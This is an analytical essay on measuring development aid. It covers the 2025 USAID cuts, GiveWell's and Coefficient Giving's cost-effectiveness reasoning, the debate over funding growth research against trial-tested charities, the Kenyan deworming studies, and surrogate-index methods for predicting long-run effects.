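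Natsios would evaluate service delivery, institution building and policy reform by separate methods, and exempt work such as scholarships and research centres from short-term targets. Pritchett, reviewing Honig's book, distinguishes accountability based on accounting from accountability based on an account, meaning a story that justifies what someone did. DFID's advisers could give such an account. But a persuasive adviser can make a failing project sound successful, so someone independent still needs to check it.

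### When not to measure impact

Even strong supporters of trials think organisations often measure the wrong things. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Mary Kay Gugerty and Dean Karlan give ten reasons not to measure a programme's impact, meaning the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. For example, the programme may still be changing, or be too small for a trial to detect any likely effect. A trade reform covers a whole country, so there is no comparison group. Sometimes earlier studies have already answered the question.

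In these cases Gugerty and Karlan recommend monitoring five things: costs, activities, whether the programme reaches the intended people, whether they use it, and what they think of it. They advise collecting data only if the organisation can and will act on it. In South Africa USAID counted activities, but data on use and opinions would have been more informative. PEPFAR's count of people who came in for drugs had the same weakness, since it did not show who stayed in treatment.

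Monitoring of this kind can show that a project is failing, but not how much good a successful one does. A funder choosing between clinics and a trade reform would still have an impact estimate for the clinics and none for the reform. For reforms and advocacy, Gugerty and Karlan suggest setting out how the policy is supposed to change and checking whether each step happens. That gives the funder some evidence about the reform, but not an estimate to compare with the clinics' results.

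### What survived the 2025 cuts

The Trump administration froze almost all foreign aid in January 2025, then announced exemptions for life-saving help such as essential medicines, food and shelter. In March the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said the government was cancelling 83 per cent of USAID's programmes, about 5,200 contracts, because they did not serve the national interest. The State Department would run the remaining thousand or so. In July the Senate removed a $400 million cut to PEPFAR from a package of spending cuts, which Congress then passed.

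None of these stated grounds concerned trial results. The exemptions favoured what Natsios calls service delivery, which fits his view that politicians protect visible, life-saving work. But officials did not explain in the announcements how they chose between individual contracts. A good reporting record did not save USAID either. In 1999, researchers at George Mason University ranked it first among 24 federal agencies for the quality of its performance reporting.

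Natsios warned in 2010 that PEPFAR and the malaria programme would collapse if their funding fell, because they had no local institutions to support them. The cuts make this prediction testable. If he is right, treatment should have held up better where earlier aid had strengthened the health ministry than in similar countries where contractors ran the clinics.

### Would more trials rebuild support?

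Some aid advocates hope that more trials will persuade politicians to restore funding. Todd Moss, in *More evidence won't save development* (2026), calls this "politically tone-deaf". He doubts that even a thousand more studies would have led Republicans in Congress to defend USAID. He would rather interview aid's former supporters in Congress to find out why they didn't defend it.

Like Pritchett, Moss thinks trials distract economists from growth. His example is an experiment that connected very poor households in western Kenya to the electricity grid. After two or three years, the households used little power and showed little benefit. Moss says this is unsurprising, because they could not afford the machines that make electricity useful. He thinks researchers should look for the benefits in workplaces, but expects trials to keep studying households because no firm would volunteer for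 blackouts. The experiment did answer a useful question for a government deciding whether to pay for household connections. But Moss says he has seen people wrongly conclude from it that electricity in general does little for development.

A reader commenting on the essay agrees with much of it but defends small-scale evidence. The reader argues that knowing what helps people become healthier, learn more and find better work is relevant to growth, and that the real failure is that researchers seldom connect the two. A study now counts as a success if it establishes a clean causal effect. The reader suggests judging it instead by whether it helps people understand or remove an obstacle to growth.

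Trials can also be worth funding even if they win no votes. Gugerty and Karlan report an estimate by Innovations for Poverty Action, the research organisation Karlan founded, that its successes had produced benefits worth 74 times its total costs. If it deserves only a tenth of the credit, the return is still 7.4 to 1, but any such share is a guess because the organisation cannot show what would have happened without it. These benefits come from governments and charities expanding programmes that work, so the estimate is compatible with Moss's view of Congress.

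## GiveWell, Open Philanthropy and evidence-based giving

Private donors don't answer to Congress, so they can fund slow or uncertain work if they expect it to do more good. Effective altruists say they want to fund whatever does the most good, but critics say the movement has favoured charities whose work is easy to test in randomised trials. They mainly criticise GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025 and gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz.

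### From a trial result to a cost per outcome

Mass treatment with the antibiotic azithromycin reduced child deaths by roughly 14 per cent in a large trial, according to Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). Suppose a charity wants to give the drug to 100,000 infants. Apart from the 14 per cent, the figures in this example are invented.

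| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Cost of treating 100,000 infants | $500,000 |
| Deaths expected without the drug | 2,000 |
| Deaths prevented if the trial result holds | 280 |
| Deaths prevented after a 20% discount, in case the drug works less well here | 224 |
| Cost per death prevented | $2,232 |

To compare the antibiotic programme with one that raises incomes, GiveWell (2026) uses a common unit, the value of doubling a year's consumption for someone who lives on $2.15 a day. Giving cash to people that poor produces about 0.003 units per dollar, which GiveWell uses as its benchmark. If preventing an infant's death counts as 100 units, the antibiotic programme produces 0.045 units per dollar, or 15 times the benchmark. In 2026 GiveWell lowered the minimum it will fund from 8 times the benchmark to 6.

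The analysts also adjust for what other donors would do. If there is an even chance that another donor would have paid for the antibiotics, there is an even chance that the grant only frees that donor's money for another use. If that use is worth twice the benchmark, the grant's value falls from 15 times the benchmark to 8.5 times. GiveWell makes further adjustments for outcomes that its main models leave out.

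Only one number in this chain comes from a trial, and the rest come from budgets, mortality statistics and judgement. GiveWell therefore does not restrict itself to effects measured in experiments. It calls its estimates "extremely rough" and also considers a charity's track record. The models still omit some factors, and GiveWell describes its way of weighing deaths against income as unsatisfactory.

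Cost-effectiveness estimates can change a lot even for a programme backed by good trials. GiveWell used to base its benchmark on the charity GiveDirectly's cash transfers. New research led it to conclude that these were three to four times as cost-effective as it had thought. GiveWell kept the benchmark at about its old value, which counts only the recipients' extra consumption, not any effects on health, mortality or the wider economy. Keeping the benchmark does not change how programmes rank against one another, but it means a programme at 6 times the benchmark is only one and a half to two times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly's.

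In 2023 GiveWell's staff looked for errors in their analyses of its four top charities. Clark (2025), in *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, reports that they found four mistakes and ten areas that needed more work. They thought these could lead GiveWell to add $5 million to $40 million of grants in 2024 and drop a similar amount, out of about $325 million.

### Gabriel's criticisms

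The philosopher Iason Gabriel, in *Effective Altruism and Its Critics* (2016), thinks it made sense for the movement to start with public health, where good evidence separates the best programmes from the worst. But he worries that evaluators will keep postponing other fields, or get used to a standard of proof that those fields cannot meet. When he wrote, all but one of the top charities that GiveWell and Giving What We Can recommended dealt with neglected tropical diseases. There were many trials on these diseases, but nobody can run such a trial on a nationwide campaign. If Gabriel is right, the bias arises when evaluators decide what to examine, before they rank anything.

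He also objects to what they measure. In one of his examples, a donor can spend an HIV budget entirely on condoms, which prevent more harm per dollar, or spend a tenth of it on drugs for people who already have the virus. Gabriel argues that people value living in a society where they can hope for treatment if they fall ill, and that a count of healthy years leaves this out. The wider the gap in effectiveness between the two programmes, the more that hope would have to be worth to justify the mixed budget. If condoms saved ten times as many lives per dollar, the mixed budget would save 9 per cent fewer lives.

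In another example, a village needs clean water. Contractors would build a better system than the villagers could, but the villagers might look after their own system for longer and learn skills they could use again. An evaluator who inspects both systems on the day they open will prefer the contractors' version. She could correct much of this error by returning in ten years, since it is easy to check whether a pump still works.

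Gabriel's last point, about political change, cites estimates that trade barriers cost people in the poorest countries about $100 billion a year. A campaign against these barriers could therefore be the best use of money even if it will probably fail. If a campaign raised the chance of removing a tenth of that cost by 0.1 percentage points, its expected value would be $10 million for each year that the change lasted. But the 0.1 is a guess, and the whole result depends on it.

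A forum reply, *Iason Gabriel writes what's wrong with effective altruism*, objects that contrived thought experiments do not show GiveWell making any bad decision. It says that GiveWell knows the limits of trials, and that a critic should point to a real grant that went wrong because of them. This is a fair demand, since Gabriel's examples show how an evaluator could go wrong but not whether GiveWell did. Gabriel himself credited GiveWell with reducing its reliance on counting healthy years, and Open Philanthropy with using natural experiments to judge campaigns for prison reform. He thought the effective altruism movement still lacked clear public standards for judging advocacy.

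A preference for strong evidence may not fully explain which work effective altruists support. Gabriel and McElwee (2019), in *Effective altruism, global poverty, and systemic change*, point out that the movement takes work on human extinction seriously, even though the evidence for it is weaker than for most political reform. They think the movement neglects work with moderate evidence and moderately large benefits because its members would rather stay politically neutral. If they are right, a funder could accept weak evidence and still avoid campaigning for tax reform.

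### A think tank against a malaria charity

In *Growth and the case against randomista development*, a 2020 forum post, John Halstead and Hauke Hillebrandt argue that effective altruists overlook research on economic growth and advocacy for policies that promote it. They think this work can do more for people alive today than charities tested in trials, and they cite Pritchett's figures, which show that growth reduces poverty far more than anti-poverty programmes do. They predict that about four person-years of research would find opportunities substantially better than GiveWell's top charities.

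Halstead and Hillebrandt argue partly from history. They point out that bed nets do not explain why Danes are richer than Ugandans, and that in a survey of 4,000 people in three Indian states about escaping poverty, only three named help from an NGO. But a programme that has never had much money cannot explain much of the difference between rich and poor, however much good it does per dollar. Halstead and Hillebrandt also calculate that the world's economists cost about $300 billion over 50 years, and that this would have been a better use of money than the graduation programme if its only effect had been to raise the chance of China's boom by four percentage points. This is an average for the whole profession, but a donor needs to know what the next economist would add. They accept that the answer depends on what is available to fund.

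Their cost-effectiveness model is about a single think tank, the Indian Council for Research on International Economic Relations, which the Ford Foundation helped to fund. Pritchett believes the council influenced the reforms behind India's faster growth, and he assumes the foundation gave $36 million. The table shows the model with inputs that favour growth and with inputs that favour tested charities.

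| Input or result | Favours growth | Favours tested charities |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the grant creates an effective think tank | 50% | 10% |
| Chance that the think tank brings about the growth | 10% | 1% |
| Value of the growth | $3,572 billion | $455 billion |
| Benefit per dollar, think tank | $4,961 | $12.60 |
| Benefit per dollar, rival charity | $1.70 | $5.10 |
| Think tank's advantage | 2,918 times | 2.5 times |

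The comparison in the first column is with the graduation programme, and in the second with Malaria Consortium, which Halstead and Hillebrandt take to be three times as cost-effective. They say only that the two options are then on a similar level. The 2.5 figure follows from Pritchett's total for Vietnam, the median case in his sample.

The think tank's advantage shrinks by a factor of nearly 1,200 between the columns. The two probabilities account for a factor of 50, the size of the boom for about 8 and the choice of comparison for 3. The result therefore depends mainly on the chance that a grant changes a country's policy, the input with the least evidence. With the cautious figures for everything else, the think tank and the malaria charity tie when that chance is about 1 in 2,500, which is lower than Pritchett's pessimistic figure of 1 in 1,000.

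Even the pessimistic figure may be too high for a donor choosing in advance. Pritchett picked this think tank because India later boomed. That donor would also have funded think tanks in countries where no boom followed, and the model should include the cost of those grants.

### Replies to the growth argument

An Open Philanthropy employee replied that the model should measure welfare rather than dollars. People in rich countries may be a hundred times richer than people in poor ones without having lives a hundred times better. The employee gave the example of relaxing American planning rules. If that raised US output by 5 per cent, it would be worth six times as much in dollars as all of India's growth episodes in the model, though it seems far less valuable morally. The employee preferred a logarithmic scale, on which each doubling of income counts equally.

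This objection matters more in the second column. If a dollar does five times as much good for a charity's recipients as for the average person in a growing economy, the think tank's advantage in the first column falls from 2,918 to about 580, so it still does far more good than the malaria charity. In the second column it falls from 2.5 to 0.5, so the malaria charity does more good. Halstead agreed that welfare was the better measure but pointed out that many of the booms began in extremely poor countries.

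The model also leaves out harm. Pritchett's 20 largest accelerations were worth $30 trillion, while the 20 largest slowdowns cost $35 trillion, and economists contributed to some of the slowdowns. Halstead and Hillebrandt answer that nobody can claim both that advice has no influence and that it is dangerously influential, but a sceptic need not claim both. If a think tank had a 1 per cent chance of causing a boom and a 0.5 per cent chance of causing an equally large slump, its expected benefit would be half the model's estimate.

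Other readers doubted that a lack of money was holding back reform. One argued that governments had already dropped most of the plainly terrible policies, and that the remaining problems were local politics and poor implementation. Hillebrandt replied that a fifth of countries still had bad policies. A Brazilian living in Chile wrote that voters there were fighting the policies that had made the country rich, and would see foreign donors as greedy outsiders. An academic economist thought the model's inputs were guesses, and saw little reason to believe that paying for more economists would help much.

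These replies don't show that growth work is worse than malaria nets, but they do show that the answer depends heavily on numbers that reasonable people could set ten times higher or lower. Halstead and Hillebrandt's more modest claim, that the movement should have investigated the question, holds up better, because a few years of research would have cost little compared with the more than $150 million a year at stake.

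### Hits and separate budgets

Open Philanthropy already had a way of justifying work with poor odds, which it calls hits-based giving. It accepts that most of its riskier grants will achieve little, and hopes that a few very large successes will make up for the rest. If it makes 20 grants of equal size and 19 achieve nothing, the twentieth must do at least 20 times as much good per dollar as a safe alternative for the set to match it.

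Whether the funder can learn from its results depends on the odds of success. If they are 1 in 20, it will see some successes within a few years and can tell whether the strategy is working. If they are 1 in 1,000, as in the cautious version of the think-tank model, it probably can't. A funder that gave away $1 billion a year entirely in grants of $36 million could back about 280 think tanks in a decade. The chance that none succeeded would be 76 per cent, compared with 97 per cent if the true odds were 1 in 10,000, so ten years of failure would barely help the funder tell a good bet from a bad one.

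Open Philanthropy also divides its money between worldviews, or sets of moral and factual beliefs. Someone who gives great weight to future generations will rank causes differently from someone who cares mainly about people alive today or someone who puts farm animals first. If the funder ranked all grants together, small changes in these beliefs could send all the money to a single cause. Separate budgets let it fund the best work by each worldview's standards. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger writes that the funder still has to make some zero-sum choices between these budgets.

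This arrangement resembles the remedy implied by Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, which is to pay for measurable and unmeasurable work separately. But the categories don't follow that division. Policy reform and malaria nets both come under "global health and wellbeing", where they compete by estimated cost-effectiveness. In 2026 Coefficient Giving lowered the minimum there from one healthy year of life, or an equivalent benefit, per $50 to one per $100. A policy grant can qualify without a trial, but it needs at least a rough estimate of its cost-effectiveness.

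### Where the money went

GiveWell had funded some policy work before 2020, including a centre that campaigns for pesticide rules to prevent suicides. A GiveWell employee answered Halstead and Hillebrandt by listing other policies GiveWell was looking into, such as alcohol control and limits on lead paint. The employee said GiveWell would leave economic growth until later because it results from many interacting causes.

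GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2024* and GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* show what happened to its spending. Each reporting year runs from February to January.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total directed | $397 million | $427 million |
| Top charities | 76% | 29% |
| Other programmes | 24% | 71% |
| Malaria | 68% (prevention only) | 39% (including treatment) |
| Vaccination | 3% | 12% |
| Water | 1% | 8% |
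| Livelihoods | 2% | 3% |

GiveWell explains that the top charities' share fell because of how much those charities needed in 2025, not because its opinion of them changed. The largest item under "other programmes" is $63 million for Malaria Consortium to distribute insecticide-treated nets in Nigeria. The Against Malaria Foundation is a top charity for distributing the same kind of net. Without the $63 million, the share for other programmes falls from 71 to 56 per cent.

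The rest is more varied than before, though most of it still pays for health care or health care research. Grants for strengthening health systems were about $4 million, or 1 per cent of the total. The 2025 list has no heading for lead exposure, alcohol control or economic growth, but GiveWell hired a programme officer for livelihoods and paid for research on rural bridges and new forms of cash transfer. By July 2026 it had committed over $400 million for the year and expected the total to approach or exceed $1 billion, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026).

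Coefficient Giving moved further from trials. Its early grants on lead were small. Longterm Wiki's *Pure Earth* records one of $2.13 million to the charity Pure Earth in 2021, made on GiveWell's recommendation. It later set up a Lead Exposure Action Fund with other donors. Coefficient Giving's *Multidonor funds* reports that annual funding for work on lead then grew from under $15 million to over $70 million, and that 31 governments promised serious action. In 2025 Coefficient Giving started a $120 million Abundance and Growth Fund, whose areas of work include making it easier to build houses. It also appointed Justin Sandefur, an economist from the Center for Global Development, to lead a new fund for growth in poorer countries. Berger wrote that Coefficient Giving was "(finally)" doing more on growth, five years after Halstead and Hillebrandt's post.

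Coefficient Giving's largest recent commitment, however, was to GiveWell's recommendations. It had directed $100 million a year to them from 2023 to 2025 and planned $175 million for 2026. In July 2026 it raised this to $1 billion, nearly doubling the total it had committed to them over the previous ten years. Part of the money went into Coefficient Giving's largest grant ever, $276 million with GiveWell for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

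### How the policy grants turned out

Coefficient Giving counts policy work among its successes. It was the first major funder of the campaign to let American cities build more housing, and its grantees helped win reforms in New York and California that it expects to allow hundreds of thousands of new homes. Coefficient Giving's *Global Growth* says that exploratory grants for growth in poorer countries produced positive results.

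A hits-based funder can always name some hits, so a list of them is weak evidence that the strategy works. A better test would follow the study of USAID's innovation fund, which compared the benefits of five projects with the cost of all 41. Coefficient Giving could compare a cautious estimate of what its housing and lead grants achieved with the cost of its entire policy portfolio, including failures. It would also have to estimate how much of the change would have happened without its money, which is harder for a law than for a delivery of mosquito nets.

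### Bias or a reasonable preference

Coefficient Giving's stated reasons for the billion dollars for GiveWell have little to do with measurement, although the funding may look like a return to measurable work. By Coefficient Giving's own conversion, its new minimum cost-effectiveness is about 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark, and GiveWell was still turning down anything below 6 times the benchmark. Moving money to GiveWell should therefore do more good until the two minimums meet. Health programmes can also absorb far more money than advocacy or research.

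This second reason makes shares of spending a poor measure of bias. Suppose growth grants are worth 20 times the benchmark but only $50 million of them exist, while nets worth 6 times the benchmark could absorb $1 billion. An unbiased funder with $1.05 billion would fund both in full, and growth would get less than 5 per cent of the money. Coefficient Giving began trying to enlarge the smaller category in September 2026, when it offered between $200,000 and more than $50 million to people who want to start or expand funds for neglected problems (*We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving*, 2026).

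Open Philanthropy's leaders disagree about one further reason to fund GiveWell's grants. Berger sees some extra value in them because they are safer and better evidenced, but his colleague Otis Reid thinks the cost-effectiveness estimates already account for this. If Reid is right, Berger is counting the same doubt twice, which would be a small bias towards measurable work. Berger calls the extra value modest, so it cannot explain much of a billion dollars in funding.

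GiveWell's early concentration on trials looks like a real bias in what it chose to examine, and it has only partly corrected this. It now considers many more health programmes, but still not work on economic growth. That is a reasonable specialisation if another funder covers growth, as Coefficient Giving has begun to do, but the gap matters more now that GiveWell allocates so much of the money. Commenters on *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* asked for a wider range of evaluators and approaches, and one repeated the old argument about trials and growth.

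The figures for Coefficient Giving are consistent with a slow start on growth, followed by a reasonable preference for work that can use more money. Rejecting growth proposals that it expected, after shrinkage, to do more good per dollar than the nets it funds would suggest a persisting bias.

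## Deworming in Kenya: measuring effects decades later

For years GiveWell's top charities included programmes that give schoolchildren deworming pills, mainly because the children might earn more as adults. A trial of ordinary length is too short to measure adult income. The main evidence comes from a project in Busia, the part of western Kenya where Michael Kremer and others ran their early trials. Researchers have now followed the project's participants for more than 20 years. Their work is a good test of whether researchers can assess long-run effects by waiting long enough or finding a substitute for waiting.

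### The school trial

Intestinal worms infect about one person in five worldwide and can cause anaemia and stunted growth. Deworming drugs are safe and cost less than $1 per child per year. Testing a child costs far more, so programmes usually treat everyone.

In 1998 an NGO began a deworming project in 75 Busia primary schools with more than 32,000 pupils. Over 90 per cent of the children had worms. The NGO could not afford to start everywhere at once, so 25 schools began treatment in 1998, another 25 in 1999 and the last 25 in 2001. Miguel and Kremer (2004), in *Worms*, used this delay as an experiment. Children in the 50 early schools got an average of 2.4 more years of treatment than children in the late ones. The trial therefore compares longer with shorter treatment, and any benefit from the pills in the late schools reduces the measured effect.

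Treatment also protects other children by reducing transmission. In an earlier working paper, Miguel and Kremer (2001) argued that trials that treat only some pupils in a school understate the benefit, because untreated classmates gain too. Comparing whole schools avoids much of this problem. In the Busia schools, Miguel and Kremer found that deworming cut absence by a quarter and improved the health of untreated children nearby, but did not raise test scores.

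### Twenty years of follow-up

In 2003 the researchers began tracking a random sample of about 7,500 of the pupils, including those who moved to other parts of Kenya or abroad. Hamory, Miguel and colleagues (2021), in *Twenty-year economic impacts of deworming*, report surveys made about 10, 15 and 20 years after treatment began. In the last of these they reached 84 per cent of the participants still alive, with similar rates in the early and late schools. (This is an effective rate. The team searched intensively for some of the people who were hard to find and gave them extra weight.)

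The table gives their results in 2017 dollars, adjusted for Kenyan prices. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Annual outcome | Average in late schools | Gain in early schools | Range | Gain as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household consumption per person (15 and 20 years) | $2,156 | $305 | −$7 to $617 | 14% |
| Participant's own earnings (10, 15 and 20 years) | $1,218 | $80 | −$69 to $229 | 7% |
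| Household earnings per person (20 years) | $1,296 | $239 | −$14 to $492 | 18% |

None of these gains is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, which Hamory and colleagues list as a limitation. The gains were concentrated among participants who were over 12 in 1998. Their consumption was $886 higher, while that of younger participants was $179 lower, though the decrease could easily be due to chance. Before analysing the 20-year data, the team predicted that the difference between age groups would nearly disappear. It didn't, and their explanations are tentative.

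Deworming is so cheap that much smaller gains would justify it. Hamory and colleagues calculate that an extra $8 a year between years 10 and 25 would give a 10 per cent return, and they estimate the actual return at 37 per cent or more. But the trial could not have detected a gain of $8, because the standard error for earnings is $76. A study would need a standard error of about $3 to have a good chance of detecting that gain. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, this would take roughly 700 times as many schools. *Deworming and Development* warned in 2009 that trials able to detect such small gains might be prohibitively large and long. A worthwhile effect can therefore remain unassessable even after a long follow-up that traces everyone.

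The newest results concern the participants' own children. In *Intergenerational Child Mortality Impacts of Deworming*, Walker, Asman and colleagues (2026) find that 17 fewer children per 1,000 (95 per cent confidence interval about 3 to 31) died before the age of five if their parent had attended an early school, a fall of 23 per cent. A second experiment within the project also suggests that deworming reduced child deaths. In 2001 the NGO began charging parents at half of the early schools, chosen at random, and the share of pupils taking the drugs fell from 75 to 18 per cent. Participants from those schools later lost 15 more children per 1,000 than participants from the early schools that stayed free. This makes it harder to attribute the long-run gains to a chance difference between the early and late schools, though both experiments took place in the same district during the same few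 years.

### The worm wars

Researchers have argued over the trial so fiercely that the dispute became known as the "worm wars". One complaint is that the trial did not assign schools to groups strictly at random. Its researchers listed the schools by area and size and put every third one in the same group. David Roodman, a GiveWell adviser, tested whether the groups differed at the start and was mostly reassured.

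In 2015 epidemiologists published reanalyses of the original data, having found coding errors that had exaggerated how far the benefits spread to neighbouring schools. The evidence that treated schools had better attendance was strong when they pooled the two years of data but weak when they analysed each year separately. These criticisms concern the early results. The later income estimates come from new surveys, although they depend on the same assignment of schools.

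The dispute also concerns dozens of shorter trials. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, and the Campbell Collaboration, which reviews social programmes, concluded that mass deworming had little or no average effect on nutrition or schooling. A team led by the economist Kevin Croke included more data and found a significant gain in weight. *Mass Deworming Replicability Adjustment* (2022), by the charity analysis group SoGive, sets out the estimates.

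| Review | Average weight gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cochrane, 2015 | 0.08 kg | −0.11 to 0.27 |
| Campbell, 2016 | 0.09 kg | −0.09 to 0.28 |
| Croke, 2016 | 0.13 kg | 0.03 to 0.24 |
| Cochrane, 2019 | 0.11 kg | −0.01 to 0.24 |

The reviewers disagree much less about the size of the gain than about whether they can rule out zero. An average gain of 0.1 kg looks small partly because many of the children had no worms or only a few. *Should the WHO withdraw support for mass deworming?* estimates a gain of about 0.3 kg per infected child by dividing the effect in each trial by the share of children infected. In trials that treated only children who had tested positive, the gain was between 0.5 and 0.75 kg.

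Weak early results are therefore compatible with real gains later. If one child in ten is sick enough to benefit, the average barely changes, but that child may stay in school longer and find better work. The older participants from early schools in Busia completed almost half a year more schooling and were more likely to hear about a job from a primary school classmate. Across all ages, participants from these schools were more likely to live in towns and worked about two more hours a week outside farming. These changes could build on one another over time, and weighing children after a year would not have detected them.

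Chance could also explain a large late effect after a weak early one. SoGive adds that parents may have sent their children to school more often because pills were promised, in which case the gains would come from schooling rather than from killing worms. Conditions in Busia were also unusual, because the 1997–98 El Niño floods probably worsened infections.

Evidence from outside Kenya offers some support. *The Case for Mass Treatment of Intestinal Helminths in Endemic Areas* cites a programme in Uganda, where children exposed to more years of deworming scored higher in reading and arithmetic seven or eight years later. A study of a hookworm campaign in the American South in the 1910s found large gains in income, but another researcher reached different conclusions about the same campaign. Neither study measured the effect of a modern programme on adult income, so a funder who wants that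 figure has to rely on the evidence from Busia alone.

### How much of the estimate GiveWell keeps

GiveWell combines the Busia results for earnings and consumption into a gain of about 11 per cent. Before looking at that result, its analysts would have expected about 1 per cent, based on deworming's effects on health and other things that might raise income. After looking at it, their best guess is 1.4 per cent, which is 13 per cent of the measured effect.

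This is an informal version of shrinkage. Twenty years of data moved GiveWell's expected effect on income from 1 to 1.4 per cent, although the study found 11 per cent. In the standard formula, that means giving the study a weight of about 0.04. The discount is severe, but it is reasonable if the analysts were right to be fairly sure beforehand that any effect would be small.

A 1.4 per cent gain in average consumption in the late schools is about $30 a year instead of $305. GiveWell then reduces the gain again for places with fewer worms. Its 2017 analysis reduced it roughly tenfold, which would leave about $3, less than the $8 a year that Hamory and colleagues' calculation requires. But Hamory and colleagues assume that the gains stop after 25 years and discount future income at 10 per cent a year, while GiveWell assumes 40 years of gains and discounts at 4 per cent. Whether deworming is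 worth funding can therefore depend on gains in years that no survey has yet covered.

The Happier Lives Institute's *Deworming and decay* criticised GiveWell for assuming that the gains stay constant over a working life, when the survey results seemed to show them shrinking. Measured in logarithms, which roughly capture percentage differences, the effect on earnings fell from 0.23 after ten years to 0.04 after twenty. The effect in dollars hardly changed ($87, $83 and $85 in the three surveys), but it became a smaller share of earnings as everyone's earnings rose. In *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay*, Cohen accepts that the effect may be fading but gives this only even odds. The surveys are noisy, and the ten-year round left out farm profits and included many people who were still at school. Of ten other long-run studies of childhood programmes, three found shrinking effects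 on income, two found growing ones and five were mixed. GiveWell settled on a further reduction of 10 per cent.

In 2022 GiveWell removed deworming from its top charities. Devex's *GiveWell drops four deworming programs* reports that GiveWell still considered the programmes highly cost-effective because of a small chance of large income gains, but too uncertain for the list, for which it now required more confidence. It continued to make some deworming grants, and in May 2025 it extended support in Nigeria, where it had earlier estimated that deworming was 11 to 15 times as cost-effective as giving people cash (GiveWell, 2025). But it no longer treated deworming as a priority, partly because the grants were small for the staff time they took and the benefits of continuing were hard to quantify.

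GiveWell gave up some work because it was hard to assess, which a critic could call measurability bias. But staff time is limited, and GiveWell had funded deworming for years for a distant and doubtful benefit, which an evaluator interested only in quick, certain results would not have done. It also had a good reason to stop in Kenya, where the share of children with soil-transmitted worms fell from 32 per cent in 2012 to 6 per cent about a decade later.

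### Predicting the late outcome from early ones

Drug regulators often accept a single early measurement in place of survival data. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) combines several early outcomes into one forecast of a late outcome. The method needs a trial that recorded the early outcomes and a second dataset with both the early and late outcomes.

Suppose a job-training trial has run for 18 months and a funder wants to know its effect on employment nine years after it began. The figures here are invented. Using older records, an analyst estimates how early employment predicts employment at nine years:

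chance of a job at nine years = 30% + 10 points if employed in the first quarter + 25 points if employed in the sixth

She then uses this equation to calculate a predicted chance, the surrogate index, for everyone in the trial, and compares the average index in the training and control groups. If training raised employment by 2 percentage points in the first quarter and 10 in the sixth, the predicted effect at nine years is 0.10 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.7 points.

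Athey and colleagues tested the method on a California job-training experiment with nine years of results. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the programme's long-run effect on average employment. The standard errors were 35 per cent smaller than those from the actual nine-year outcomes, because the index leaves out the many later events unrelated to the training. Getting the same precision from the actual outcomes would take about 2.4 times as many participants. However, the smaller standard errors do not account for the possibility that the method's assumptions are wrong.

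The test conditions were also favourable. According to a World Bank blog post, Athey and colleagues estimated the prediction equation from people who had received the training at one of the experiment's own sites. A funder with a new programme would usually have to use an equation estimated from different people in a different place.

### When the prediction fails

The method needs a properly randomised trial and two assumptions, which *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) states formally. One is comparability, meaning that the early outcomes predict the late one in the same way in both datasets. If employers value early work experience less than they did when the older records began, the forecast will be too high.

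The other assumption is surrogacy. Once the analyst knows a person's early outcomes and background, knowing whether that person got the programme must not help her predict the late outcome. This fails if the programme also affects the late outcome in a way that the early outcomes don't capture. Training might teach a skill that helps only after ten years, and the index would leave that benefit out. Adding more early outcomes makes such an omission less likely.

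Surrogacy can fail even if the programme affects late outcomes only through the early ones. Ambitious people may be more likely to have a job both early and late, so early employment will predict late employment partly because of ambition. A programme that finds people early jobs without making them more ambitious will then look better than it is. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that hidden causes of this kind can make the predicted effect too large. In the worst case, a programme improves the early outcome but harms the late one, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

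Predictions of deworming's long-term effects depend heavily on which early outcomes are used. An index built from test scores and weight would have predicted almost no gain in income. By 2007, participants from the early schools had spent about 0.15 more years in school. Assuming a year of school raises adult income by 10 per cent, the predicted gain is 1.5 per cent. That is close to GiveWell's 1.4 per cent and far below the 14 per cent gain in consumption that Hamory and colleagues measured. The similarity to GiveWell's figure is unsurprising, because GiveWell's prior also rests on the ways deworming might plausibly raise income. Either the measured gain is mostly luck or deworming helps people in ways those early outcomes miss, and the survey data are too noisy to tell which explanation is right.

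Deworming improved women's schooling, test scores and health more than men's, yet the estimated income gains were larger for men. An analyst who used the same equation to predict income for both sexes would probably have predicted larger gains for women. She could correct this with separate equations if her older data showed that schooling raises women's incomes less than men's.

### The limits of waiting

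Researchers can use long surveys and surrogate indices to assess effects over decades on people they can name and find. In Busia they have even assessed effects on the next generation. Effects on people outside the sample are harder to account for. If a dewormed man gets a factory job that would have gone to someone else, the survey records his higher wage but not the other person's loss. SoGive tries to allow for this by counting only the gain from self-employment, which cuts the estimated gain from 11 per cent to less than 4. That adjustment may be too large, since healthier workers may also produce more for their employers.

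The effects of institutional change are harder to measure, because a national reform may leave no comparison group to follow. An analyst could try to predict the results from earlier reforms, but there are few of them and each took place under different conditions.

Effects on the distant future are even harder to estimate. To learn how today's outcomes predict life in 200 years, an analyst would need records that began 200 years ago, and would have to assume that the same relationships still hold. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) describes industry research in which companies use surrogates to judge changes to their products. The short run in that research can be as little as seven days. The long run depends on the product, but companies can usually observe it eventually and check their forecasts, which nobody can do for a forecast about people born centuries from now.

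Waiting also has drawbacks, as it does with slow drug trials. At the same discount of 5 per cent a year, a programme that starts after 20 years of study is worth 36 per cent as much as one that starts now. By then, the children who needed it in the meantime have grown up, and the findings may no longer apply. When Walker and colleagues reported fewer deaths among participants' children, worms had already become much rarer in Kenya and GiveWell was preparing to leave.

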